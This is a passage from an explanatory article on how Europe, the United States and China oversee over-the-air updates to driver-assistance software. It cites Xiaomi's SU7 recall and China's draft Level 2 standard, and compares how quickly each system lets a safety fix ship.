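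In September 2025, nearly six months after the crash, Xiaomi recalled almost 117,000 SU7s. The market regulator said that the motorway assistance might not adequately recognise, warn of or handle certain extreme situations. The remedy was again an over-the-air update.

In the same month the industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for combined driver assistance, the Chinese term for Level 2. The draft distinguished between systems that keep to one lane, systems that can change lanes and systems that follow a navigation route. It set requirements for driver monitoring, data recording, and tests on tracks and roads, and the ministry proposed to apply it from 2027. In January 2026 China's delegate told the UN working group that the country was still developing its standard and was watching Regulation 171 closely. Claims Journal reports that Tesla began sending its assisted-driving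 software to some cars in China on 4 December 2026.

### Who checks, when, and how fast a fix can ship

| | Europe | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks an update | The manufacturer, then the approval authority if the update modifies the approved type | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, which files the update with the government and may need approval |
| When the government looks | Before release, and again through regular reports | After release, if crashes or complaints suggest a defect | Before release, and again if a defect appears |
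| How fast a fix can ship | Depends on the route; the regulation sets no deadline | As soon as the manufacturer is ready | After the filing and any approval |

Tesla corrected its 2021 braking fault within about a day. In Europe, it could probably have restored the previous approved version just as fast. To release newly written software, it would first have had to decide whether the correction modified the approved type and, if so, wait for the authority's decision. If the correction works, crashes that it would have prevented happen during the wait.

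The American approach is the weakest safeguard against the detector that misses more pedestrians at night, because the regulator would have to notice a small rise in crashes without mileage data for night driving. A European authority could stop the release if the manufacturer has separated its test results by light conditions and considers new weights a change worth reporting. Chinese officials could also stop it after receiving a filing, but only if they ask for results separated in this way.

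Regulators could reduce the burden of checking by treating types of change differently, as RDW did in November when it allowed a stricter speed limit without amending the approval. An update that only lowers a speed or switches off a faulty function could ship immediately, with the evidence submitted later. An update that adds roads or weather conditions, or replaces the network, would wait for tests. Some urgent fixes would still be hard to classify. For example, a correction for false braking can make the car brake later for a pedestrian, even though it may look like a restriction on the software.
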